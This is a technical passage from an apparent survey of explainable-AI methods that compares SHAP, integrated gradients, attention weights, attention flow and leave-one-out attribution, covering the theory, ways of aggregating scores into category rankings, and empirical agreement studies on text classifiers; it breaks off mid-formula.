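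Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, asked which of these scores are Shapley values of some game. They argue that if attention weights are Shapley values, completeness requires the payoff to be the total attention that the players give. Every position that attends to others gives weights that sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to the payoff of any group it joins, and its Shapley value is 1. All such positions would then have equal scores, which contradicts the premise that some receive more attention than others. A position that attends to nothing adds 0, because the attention it would have received goes elsewhere when it is absent. Only perfectly even attention avoids the contradiction. They extend the argument to rollout.

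For leave-one-out they split the average over orders into the orders in which token $i$ comes last and all the rest:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\,\mathrm{LOO}_i+\frac1{n!}\sum_{\text{orders where } i \text{ is not last}}\bigl[v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$. They conclude that the two scores differ whenever the second term is not zero, which leaves as the degenerate case a token that contributes nothing until all the others are present. The split is correct but the exception is not. The scores are equal when the second term is $(n-1)/n$ times the leave-one-out score, and that holds for every additive model. In their degenerate case, by contrast, the Shapley value is only $1/n$ of the leave-one-out score, as in the conjunction $ab$, where the scores are 1/2 and 1. The general point survives, since interactions in a deep network will seldom cancel so neatly.

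Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that attention flows are Shapley values if all the players are tokens in the same layer. The payoff of a group is the flow that passes through its members, and blocking one token removes exactly its own flow. The Shapley values therefore divide attention flow among the tokens, rather than the class score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that this payoff reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct. With plain attention weights as capacities, the flow is also the same whichever class is being explained.

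Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a flaw in the proof. Flows from tokens in the same layer may have to share limited capacity further along the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same position, which can pass on only 0.5. The maximum flow is 0.5 with either token alone or with both together. The tokens are again redundant, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. A standard flow algorithm may instead return 0.5 for one token and 0 for the other, though the two are interchangeable. Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. They note that this makes each flow trivially a Shapley value. In the example, the two scores then add up to 1, twice what the network can carry.

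Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values in the same way, by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. This includes attention weights and leave-one-out scores, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's negative results hold only for payoffs tied to the model's actual behaviour. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, repair the positive result differently. They report that in practice a network often has many maximum flows, so they add a penalty term that selects one, which they prove to be a Shapley value. The payoff is still a flow. They also offer capacities based on the gradients of the attention weights, which make the scores specific to a class.

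Eggen and colleagues build Shapley values from an attention-based payoff, which they acknowledge is a proxy for the model. In their simplest version, a group's payoff is the sum, over its tokens, of the attention from CLS multiplied by the positive part of its gradient. This payoff is additive, so each token's Shapley value is its term in the sum. They state that such scores are faithful to the proxy, and to the model only as far as the proxy approximates it. The guarantees of Shapley values, such as a zero score for a token that never matters, also apply only to the chosen payoff. For attention flow, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that removing a token with no flow would leave the prediction unchanged. How closely attention flow follows SHAP on real classifiers has to be tested empirically.

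### The impossibility theorem

SHAP and IG also face a theorem about what users can infer from their scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees the scores for one input and wants to know how the model would behave if one feature changed slightly. They treat this as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent, both in the worst case over the models that the user considers possible. For any complete and linear method,

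$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without using the model reaches this limit. "Linear" here means that, on an additive model, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and IG meet both requirements.

A model $f$ with a single input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 1 for both $f=x$ and $f=3x-2x^2$. At the input, the first function has slope 1 and the second has slope −1, so reading a positive score as "raising this value raises the output" is correct only for the first. For $f=x^2-x$ the score is 0, yet the slope at the input is 1. The general proof constructs a model that combines any desired score with any desired behaviour near the input.

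The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a baseline of zeros or a set of training records normally does. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and the methods work for linear models.

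Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks:

- deciding whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature;
- recourse, which means telling a person whether to raise or lower a feature, such as income, to get a better decision;
- detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that affects a diagnosis.

The plain gradient gives a perfect test on the first task when the changes are small enough. It uses no baseline, so the model's behaviour far from the input cannot distort it.

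The paper also shows that these failures occur outside the worst case. For functions of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score at $x=1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The paper also reports experiments with ten networks trained on each of several real datasets and 20 test examples scored per network. The answers were checked by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and IG came close to random guessing on recourse and spurious features. Gradients and two other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

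The theorem is narrower than some citations suggest. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and IG do satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorem shows that having these properties does not enable a method to answer questions about small local changes. It does not address how to divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is the question the methods are defined to answer.

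The result also concerns features that vary continuously, such as sensor readings and laboratory values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but it does not cover a word or diagnosis code that is either present or absent. The earlier examples show a similar limit for these binary features. SHAP and IG give $a$ and $b$ scores of 0.5 each in both the redundant model $a+b-ab$ and the conjunction $ab$. Removing $a$ changes the output by 0 in the first model and by 1 in the second, so the user cannot tell from the SHAP or IG scores which change to expect.

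In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) study how much simpler a model has to be before explanations tell the user something. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of other inputs, that the prediction being explained would have allowed on its own. Marginal SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so once it has fitted enough predictions it can no longer produce arbitrary SHAP scores. Without a depth limit, a tree can always add tiny leaves that match the predictions without affecting the scores.

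Bilodeau and colleagues also show that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the components are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly, but a component's value at one point doesn't constrain its values elsewhere if it can change without limit. Plain gradients are always correct on the paper's local task, but are uninformative for differentiable functions in general for the same reason. They become informative when their size and rate of change are both bounded. Correlation makes the problem worse. When two inputs are always equal, marginal SHAP can be uninformative even on simple grid functions, because its scores depend on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data.

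The results of Günther and colleagues concern tabular data, and their standard is low, since ruling out a single pattern of predictions is enough to meet it. The results do not show that a SHAP ranking is correct for a smooth or shallow model, but they suggest that evidence of a classifier's stability around an input would make its explanation more useful.

The impossibility theorem also affects how to interpret agreement between methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. If so, a high correlation between SHAP and IG partly results from their shared axioms, and both can fail to answer the same question about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. Leave-one-out does this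 for the question of whether a prediction depends on one token when the rest of the record stays in place. It removes the token and reruns the model, though the shortened record may be off-distribution.

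## From token scores to rankings of input categories

A hospital record can contain thousands of tokens, but users often want to know about categories of input, such as whether the model relies more on vital signs or on medication. To compare categories, an analyst combines the token scores in each one and ranks the totals. Each step involves a choice, so two analysts can start from identical token scores and end with opposite rankings.

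### Sums, means and signs

Suppose a record contains 20 vital-sign readings that score 0.05 each and two medication orders that score 0.4 each. Vital signs rank first by sum (1.0 to 0.8), but medication ranks first by mean (0.4 to 0.05). Both rankings are valid, because the sum measures a category's total contribution, which grows with the number of entries, while the mean measures the contribution of a typical entry. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* (Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean absolute SHAP score per recorded value to make rarely measured inputs comparable with frequent ones.

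The example is more complicated when scores can be positive or negative. Suppose that in every record, 12 of the vital-sign readings score +0.05 and the other eight score −0.05. Both medication orders score +0.4 in half of the records and −0.4 in the other half.

| How the analyst combines the scores | Vital signs | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute token scores | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute token score | 0.05 | 0.4 |
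| Signed sum per record, made absolute, then averaged over records | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Signed sum per record, averaged over records, then made absolute | 0.2 | 0 |

The token scores are the same in every row, but the leading category changes from each row to the next, except between the two middle rows. Signed sums preserve completeness for SHAP and IG, while taking absolute values loses completeness but stops opposite effects from cancelling. When a study compares attention weights with signed SHAP sums, effects can cancel in the SHAP sums but not in the attention totals, because attention weights are never negative.

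Absolute sums also accumulate noise. Sixty irrelevant tokens whose KernelSHAP scores vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 have an expected absolute sum of about 0.96, more than that of the two medication orders. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes this problem for text classifiers. A word like "the" occurs so often that its noisy scores can add up to a high total, but dividing by the number of occurrences favours words that appear only once. The paper's remedy, for a method that marks each token as important or not, is to take a word's share of all the marked tokens and subtract a multiple of its share of the unmarked ones. In a spam-detection example, removing the words selected this way lowered the class probability more than removing those selected by sum or average.

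Length causes a similar problem in time series, where analysts often compute one Shapley value for a segment of consecutive readings. If they assign that value to every reading in the segment, a 100-reading segment with a value of 0.5 adds 50 to its channel's total, and a ten-reading segment with a value of 0.2 adds 2. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, divide the value by the segment's length, so the two segments add 0.5 and 0.2 instead. On five datasets, this usually improved results in tests that replace the highest-ranked readings, with the largest gains where segment lengths were very uneven. It makes almost no difference when segments are equally long, and equal-length segments did as well as most of the specialised segmentation methods.

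### Averaging over records and classes

In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) average over records in both ways shown in the last two rows of the table. Taking the absolute value after this averaging gives lower scores to channels that support the class in some records and count against it in others, while taking it before ranks channels by the strength of their effect in either direction. They keep only the channels that pass a cutoff on both rankings. However, both versions start with a signed mean over time, so a channel gets zero in both if its early readings raise the score as much as its later ones lower it.

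The class the analyst chooses to explain also affects whether scores cancel across records. Suppose a high glucose reading supports a prediction of death in one record and a normal reading supports a prediction of survival in another. Both scores are positive if the analyst explains the predicted class each time, but they have opposite signs if she always explains the death class.

Mean absolute scores do not distinguish a common weak effect from a rare strong one. A category that shifts the risk by 0.01 for every patient has the same mean as one that shifts it by 0.5 for 2% of patients. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that, in a mortality model for 14,407 people, some medical tests with low average importance mattered greatly for a few individuals. The paper recommends plotting one dot per person instead of one bar per feature.

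When scores are summed across records, a single extreme record can decide the ranking. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) therefore proposes ranking the phrases within each prediction, discarding those outside the top $k$, and averaging a function of the rank, such as $1/r$. A first-place phrase then contributes 1, however large its score. But if the average covers only the predictions in which a phrase reached the top $k$, a phrase that appears once can still rank first overall.

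When SHAP and IG scores are computed from class probabilities, each token's signed scores average to zero across the classes, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Averaging absolute scores avoids this but can change the ranking. If category A scores 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 for three classes and category B scores 0.1, 0.35 and −0.45, B has the higher mean absolute score (0.30 against 0.27), even though A's score for the first class is four times B's. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate ranking for each class, computed from logits so that the scores depend less on the competing classes.

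### Attention and category frequency

If a model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and 60 of them are vital signs, vital signs get a share of 0.6 only because there are more of them. A category's share of attention is therefore informative only when compared with the share it would get if attention were even.

In most cases that share is the category's frequency. An exception is GPT-2, a language model in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) divides GPT-2's total attention weight on each part of speech by the total weight on all tokens. With three tokens and even attention, the first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second's and a third of the third's, which is 61% of the total. The last token receives 11%. For such models, the comparison has to use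 even attention under the same restriction.

*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) compares how much attention binding sites receive with how often they occur, using transformers trained on protein sequences. Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of positions. In one model, the average attention head directed 13.2% of its strong attention weights to binding sites, and the most focused head directed 48.2%. Since the best of many heads can look focused by chance, Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and repeated the analysis with shuffled weights. They present the results as associations and do not claim that attention explains the models' predictions.

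Dividing a category's share of attention by its share of tokens gives 1 when attention is spread evenly. Within one record, this ratio ranks categories in the same order as mean attention per token, so the matching summary for SHAP is the mean absolute score per token. Comparing frequency-adjusted attention with summed SHAP scores would create disagreement simply because only one of them is adjusted for frequency.

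Token frequency can also make the two methods agree. If attention is nearly even across tokens and the SHAP scores are mostly noise, both sums rank the categories by their number of tokens, so the rankings match perfectly but reflect only the make-up of the record.

### Categories as Shapley players

Instead of combining token scores, an analyst can treat each category as a single player and switch all its tokens on or off together. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, study this approach and show that it generally differs from adding up token values. Let category A contain two redundant tokens, $a_1$ and $a_2$, let category C contain one token, $c$, and let

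$$f=(a_1+a_2-a_1a_2)\,c,$$

with a baseline of 0 and all inputs at 1. The output is 1 if $c$ and at least one token from A are present. As players, A and C each need the other, so each gets 1/2. As a token, $c$ adds 1 unless it comes first, which gives it 2/3. The token $a_1$ adds 1 only in the order $c, a_1, a_2$, one of six, so it gets 1/6, and so does $a_2$. Category A therefore gets 1/2 as a player but only 1/3 as a sum, and a tie becomes a clear lead for C.

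The interaction formula for Shapley values gives the general rule. For single-baseline SHAP, with $m(T)$ as the number of categories that have a token in the group $T$,

$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,\Delta(T),\qquad \phi_G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}\frac{\Delta(T)}{m(T)}.$$

Either way, an interaction between two tokens is split equally between their categories, or goes entirely to one category if both tokens belong to it. The difference comes from larger interactions that involve unequal numbers of tokens from different categories. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) likewise shows that two-way interactions between groups cancel, and proposes using the remaining gap to measure higher-order interactions.

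Under the conditional rule, correlation can produce a gap even when the model is additive. Suppose $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ are always equal, with all three at 0 in half the records and at 1 in the other half, and let $f=a_1$. When all three are 1, whichever token comes first in the ordering gets the full 0.5. Each token's value is therefore 1/6, so category A gets 1/3 and category B gets 1/6. If the categories are the players instead, each gets 1/4. Jullum and colleagues, who use the conditional rule, prove that the two approaches agree if the categories are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one per category.

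Their simulations confirm that correlation widens the gap for linear models. They also report a large gap for independent inputs with non-linear pairwise interactions. The exact values cannot differ in that case because no interaction involves more than two inputs, so the gap probably comes from estimating expectations with 1,000 random draws.

Treating categories as players takes little compute. Five categories have 32 subsets, so exact values for a single baseline take 32 model runs, however long the record. But a category's value then depends on how the analyst groups the other inputs. If she splits A into two categories of one token each, C's value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though neither the model nor C has changed. Token sums avoid this problem but depend on how the designers divided the data into tokens. Jullum and colleagues prefer category players and suggest trying several groupings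 because there is no standard one.

### TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted KernelSHAP to records with several features per event, such as the amount, type and location of a bank transaction. The record is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each event. TimeSHAP computes three kinds of score:

- An event score treats each column as a player. Switching an event off replaces all its features with their training averages.
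- A feature score treats each row as a player and switches the feature off in every event at once, so it is a category score of the kind just described.
- A cell score is for one feature in one event. To limit the number of players, TimeSHAP scores cells individually only where an important feature meets an important event, and groups the rest.

In the paper's illustration, a table of 600 cells with two important events and three important features needs only 13 players. The event scores as a set account for the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, and so do the feature scores, so adding the two sets would count that difference twice.

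Long histories still have too many events, so TimeSHAP first prunes them. It splits the record into an older block and a recent block, starting with only the latest event in the recent block. With these two blocks as the only players, exact Shapley values require four model runs. TimeSHAP moves the split back one event at a time until the absolute value of the older block's Shapley value is below a tolerance, then treats that block as a single player. Because the test uses the block's net value, two old events with strong but opposite effects could cancel, and the pruning would hide both.

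Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. In 1,000 sequences the model had flagged as fraud, pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median length from 138.5 events to 14. The share of sequences short enough to calculate scores exactly within the study's limit of 32,000 samples rose from 10% to 58%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still noisy for a ranking.

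Across all flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, and earlier events for 59%. The split varied widely between sequences. In one 286-event sequence that scored 0.84, the latest event contributed 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. Among the features, transaction type had the highest average score, 0.29, followed by event type at 0.092 and the client's age at 0.090. The age score prompted a check for bias, which found more false alarms for older clients. These averages cover only flagged sequences, so they do not show what the model relies on when it clears an account.

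### Why agreement over a few categories is weak evidence

Four categories can be ordered in 24 ways. One of these orderings matches a given method's ranking exactly, and three differ from it only by a swap of two adjacent categories. A random ranking therefore has a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67 with that method's ranking in 4 of 24 cases, or 17% of the time. Only perfect agreement has a probability below 5% by chance, and with three categories even perfect agreement occurs one time in six. A study that compares four methods has six pairs of methods, so random rankings of four categories would produce an average of one pair with a tau of at least 0.67.

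More records make each ranking more precise, but if they are averaged into one ranking per method, each comparison still has only 24 possible results. Random orderings are also too easy a baseline when both methods sum over tokens, because category frequency affects both rankings in the same way. A better test is to shuffle the token scores within each record, recompute the category totals and measure how much agreement remains.

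*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares six attribution methods, including versions of SHAP and IG, on a transformer that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The methods agreed more on phrases than on tokens. Average agreement was 0.69 for phrases and 0.61 for tokens, on a scale where 0.5 means that two methods select entirely different items and 1 means that they select the same ones. Part of the reason is that one method may highlight "the" and another the noun after it, which counts as disagreement over tokens but agreement over the phrase.

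Chance agreement rises as much as observed agreement from tokens to phrases. When Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores and applied the cutoff used for the observed figures, which varies by sentence, chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. They also give chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, which suggest a real improvement, but these assume that each method selects four tokens, and the varying cutoff often selects more. IG did not score above its own shuffled version at either level, though every method did under a stricter cutoff based on positive scores only.

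### Reporting uncertainty

A ranking of categories should come with the scores behind it and an interval for each rank. An analyst can estimate the intervals by resampling whole patients, since tokens from the same record are not independent, and recomputing the ranking each time. Methods with random sampling, such as KernelSHAP, also need repeated runs on the same records. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) recommends simultaneous intervals, which at the 95% level have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true ranks. They remain valid when the analyst singles out the top category after seeing the results, but they can be wide.

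Rank intervals also help to interpret disagreement between methods. SHAP might rank laboratory results first and vital signs second, while IG reverses them. If both categories have a rank interval of 1 to 2 under both methods, the data do not show that the methods disagree.

Studies should also report the aggregation rule in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation, including the class explained, the step at which absolute values were taken, the number of tokens per category, and the treatment of padding and special tokens. These choices can affect a category ranking as much as the baseline or the rule for absent inputs, both of which Sarpong and Commey want studies to report. Giving both the sum and the mean takes almost no extra work. If they produce different rankings, readers can see that the leading category depends on whether they care about a category's total contribution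 or the contribution of a typical entry.

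## Studies that correlate the rankings on text classifiers

SHAP, IG, attention and ablation can rank tokens differently when tokens interact, but how far apart the rankings are in a trained model has to be measured. Researchers have done this most often on text, where public datasets and small models make it easy to score thousands of predictions with several methods. The debate started with attention weights, which many papers had printed as heatmaps over a sentence on the assumption that the heavily weighted words were responsible for the prediction.

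### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on seven two-class tasks. Two involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews (short SST sentences and longer IMDB reviews). The other five use tweets that may report a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, business or world news, and hospital notes on diabetes and on anaemia. They also included question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained an averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on its own token.

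For each test text, they ranked the tokens by attention weight, by leave-one-out and by gradient. Their gradient score is the absolute value of Gradient × Input, which multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient with respect to that embedding and sums over the dimensions. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, so the score measures how the output responds to a small change in a word but omits any effect the change has through those weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect because the model recomputes its attention for the shortened text.

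The table gives the mean Kendall's tau between attention and each of the other scores, separately for the two classes.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
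| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes notes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia notes | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

Without ties, two rankings with correlation $\tau$ order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs the same way. The 0.37 on IMDB therefore means that the rankings agree on about 69% of pairs, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups they agree on 54% to 57%. Statistical significance is not very informative here because it depends on the length of the text. The correlation with gradients is significant for nearly every IMDB review but for only about 59% of SST sentences, although the mean $\tau$ is slightly higher on SST.

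Jain and Wallace attribute the higher figures for the averaging encoder to its simplicity, since the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from many words. This is a good explanation, but some of the gain follows from the arithmetic. With attention held fixed, the averaging encoder's gradient score for token $t$ (on the raw output) is $\alpha_t$ times a factor that depends only on that token. Removing the token changes the raw output by

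$$s-s_{\setminus t}=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(c_t-s),$$

where $s$ is the raw output and $c_t=\theta\cdot h_t$ is what the state at $t$ would contribute if it had all the attention. Both expressions contain the attention weight, so a token with almost no attention scores close to zero on every measure. In the BiLSTM, by contrast, the gradient for a token sums its influence on the states at all positions, each multiplied by the attention to that other position.

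The BiLSTM correlations could be low partly because tau is sensitive to the order of unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two correlate with each other better than either does with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on natural language inference. Jain and Wallace also note that the averaging encoder's attention has a correlation with leave-one-out about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's.

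Neither reply is conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate how the output responds to a change in one word, so they may rank even the unimportant words similarly. The figures for the averaging encoder partly reflect the shared factor $\alpha_t$. The diabetes notes show that tau can reflect very little of the agreement at the top of a ranking. Jain and Wallace report better agreement where a few words nearly determine the class, as they do for positive diabetes cases, but the mean tau against gradients is lower for positive cases (0.38) than for negative ones (0.47). They allow that attention may agree well with the other scores on the top few tokens. They also decline to treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and say that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

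The result held on other hospital tasks. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted readmission, death within a year, 25 diagnoses (some acute, some chronic), and complications of hip and knee surgery from notes averaging 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. The mean tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging encoder. Attention still mattered to the models' performance. For readmission, adding it to the LSTM raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.63 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An attention layer can therefore help prediction even when its weights are a poor guide to which words matter.

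### The same test with more methods and a transformer

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the methods that had been used as the standard for judging attention agree with one another. They compared attention with IG, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LIME. LIME masks random sets of tokens, runs the model on each masked text, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the token scores.

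They used two single-text datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, and three datasets of text pairs. MNLI and SNLI are for natural language inference, and Quora Question Pairs is for detecting duplicate questions. On each dataset they trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of the transformer BERT, and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. They trained each model from three random seeds and explained 500 test cases per seed. They used attention rollout from the CLS token for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. The table gives the lowest and highest mean tau across datasets.

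| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, single texts | BiLSTM, text pairs | DistilBERT, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG and GradientSHAP | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.39–0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.86–0.87 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.45–0.60 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.04–0.18 |
| LIME and IG | 0.50–0.65 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Attention and IG | 0.11–0.22 | 0.01–0.26 | 0.05–0.19 |
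| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14–0.25 | 0.09–0.32 | 0.13–0.25 |

On single texts with the BiLSTM, the methods other than attention agree fairly well with each other, but attention agrees with none of them. On DistilBERT, agreement among the other methods drops sharply, while attention's correlation with them stays about as low as before. On all five datasets, DeepLIFT correlates better with attention rollout than with IG, so anyone who rejected rollout on DistilBERT for failing to match DeepLIFT would have to reject IG as well.

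On DistilBERT, the GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP rankings are almost uncorrelated, so a report of "SHAP values" for a transformer is ambiguous unless it names the algorithm. The correlation of 0.39 to 0.55 between IG and GradientSHAP is also low for two methods so closely related. With a single baseline, GradientSHAP is a noisy estimate of IG, and Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline wherever a method needed one. If that was GradientSHAP's only baseline, both methods were estimating the same quantity, and their correlation fell below 1 because of numerical error. Some of the disagreement between less closely related methods would then also be numerical error, which more samples would remove.

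The averages hide a large spread between texts. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, rollout and IG have a mean tau of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.17. For two unrelated rankings of $n$ tokens, the standard deviation of tau is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}},$$

or 0.16 for 20 tokens. The spread is therefore close to what chance alone would produce, and a single sentence on which the two methods seem to agree is not evidence of anything.

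The model may also partly explain the low figures for the BiLSTM's attention. When Neely and colleagues trained versions with the same attention on every token, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five datasets. If a model performs as well without learned attention, there is little reason to expect its attention weights to match the importance of words. DistilBERT did depend on learned attention for some tasks. On MNLI, uniform attention reduced its accuracy from 78% to 60%, but rollout's correlations there were still low, from 0.19 to 0.27.

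Attention flow, the alternative to rollout that treats attention weights as capacities in a flow network, did no better. Neely and colleagues could not compute it for IMDb because the reviews were too long. On the other four datasets, its mean tau was 0.02 to 0.12 with GradientSHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with DeepSHAP. They present this weak agreement as a surprise, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that attention flows are Shapley values. But those values divide up attention flow, not the class score, so the theorem gave no reason to expect a match with SHAP.

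### Six ways to count agreement

Kendall's tau is only one way to compare two rankings, and people who use explanations at work rarely look at a full ranking. Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from what data scientists told them. Four of these look at the top $k$ features. The first is feature agreement, the top-$k$ overlap described earlier. The other three are stricter:

- rank agreement counts only shared features that also have the same position;
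- sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign;
- signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The remaining two measures are Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations rank in the same order. Both measures can be limited to features the user cares about. The measures can differ widely on the same explanations. For the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, feature agreement at $k=3$ is 1, but rank agreement is only 1/3, because A is the only top-three feature with the same position in both.

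Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to an LSTM that sorts AG News sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, including IG, and set $k$ to 11, about a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as severe disagreement. The highest feature agreement they mention, between the plain gradient and Gradient × Input, was 0.61.

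Two random rankings of a 44-token sentence have an expected feature agreement of 11/44, or 0.25, and an expected rank agreement of 1/44, or 0.02. A rank agreement of 0.1 is therefore poor but several times better than chance. Rank agreement is also a very strict measure, because swapping the tokens in each successive pair of a ranking reduces it to zero. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with softer versions that give credit for nearby positions.

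KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME. Yet on photographs, where both methods scored a limited number of image regions instead of single pixels, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. The model and data also differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agreement depends on the size of the scored units as well as the choice of method.

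### Do full rankings exaggerate the disagreement?

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is the wrong measure of agreement between explanations. In their example, two methods explain why "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." is classified as positive. One gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. The other gives "great" 0.80 and the same six words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01. A reader would say that the explanations match, but Kendall's tau is $(6-15)/21=-0.43$, because the methods agree on the order of the six pairs that include "great" and disagree on all 15 pairs among the other words. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

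The example shows a defect in tau, but also one in Pearson's correlation, which a single large score can dominate. The two methods' top three words have only "great" in common, an overlap of 1/3, which is below the 3/7 expected by chance. The explanations therefore agree for a user who needs only the main word, but not for one who needs a list.

On real classifiers, Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, IG, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, and found Pearson's correlation at least as high as tau throughout, and nearly always higher. For DeepLIFT and IG on a BiLSTM that separates subjective from objective sentences, Pearson's correlation was 0.64 and tau was 0.43. They take the higher figures as a better estimate of agreement. However, the two coefficients have different scales. For scores with a joint normal distribution, Pearson's $r$ and tau satisfy

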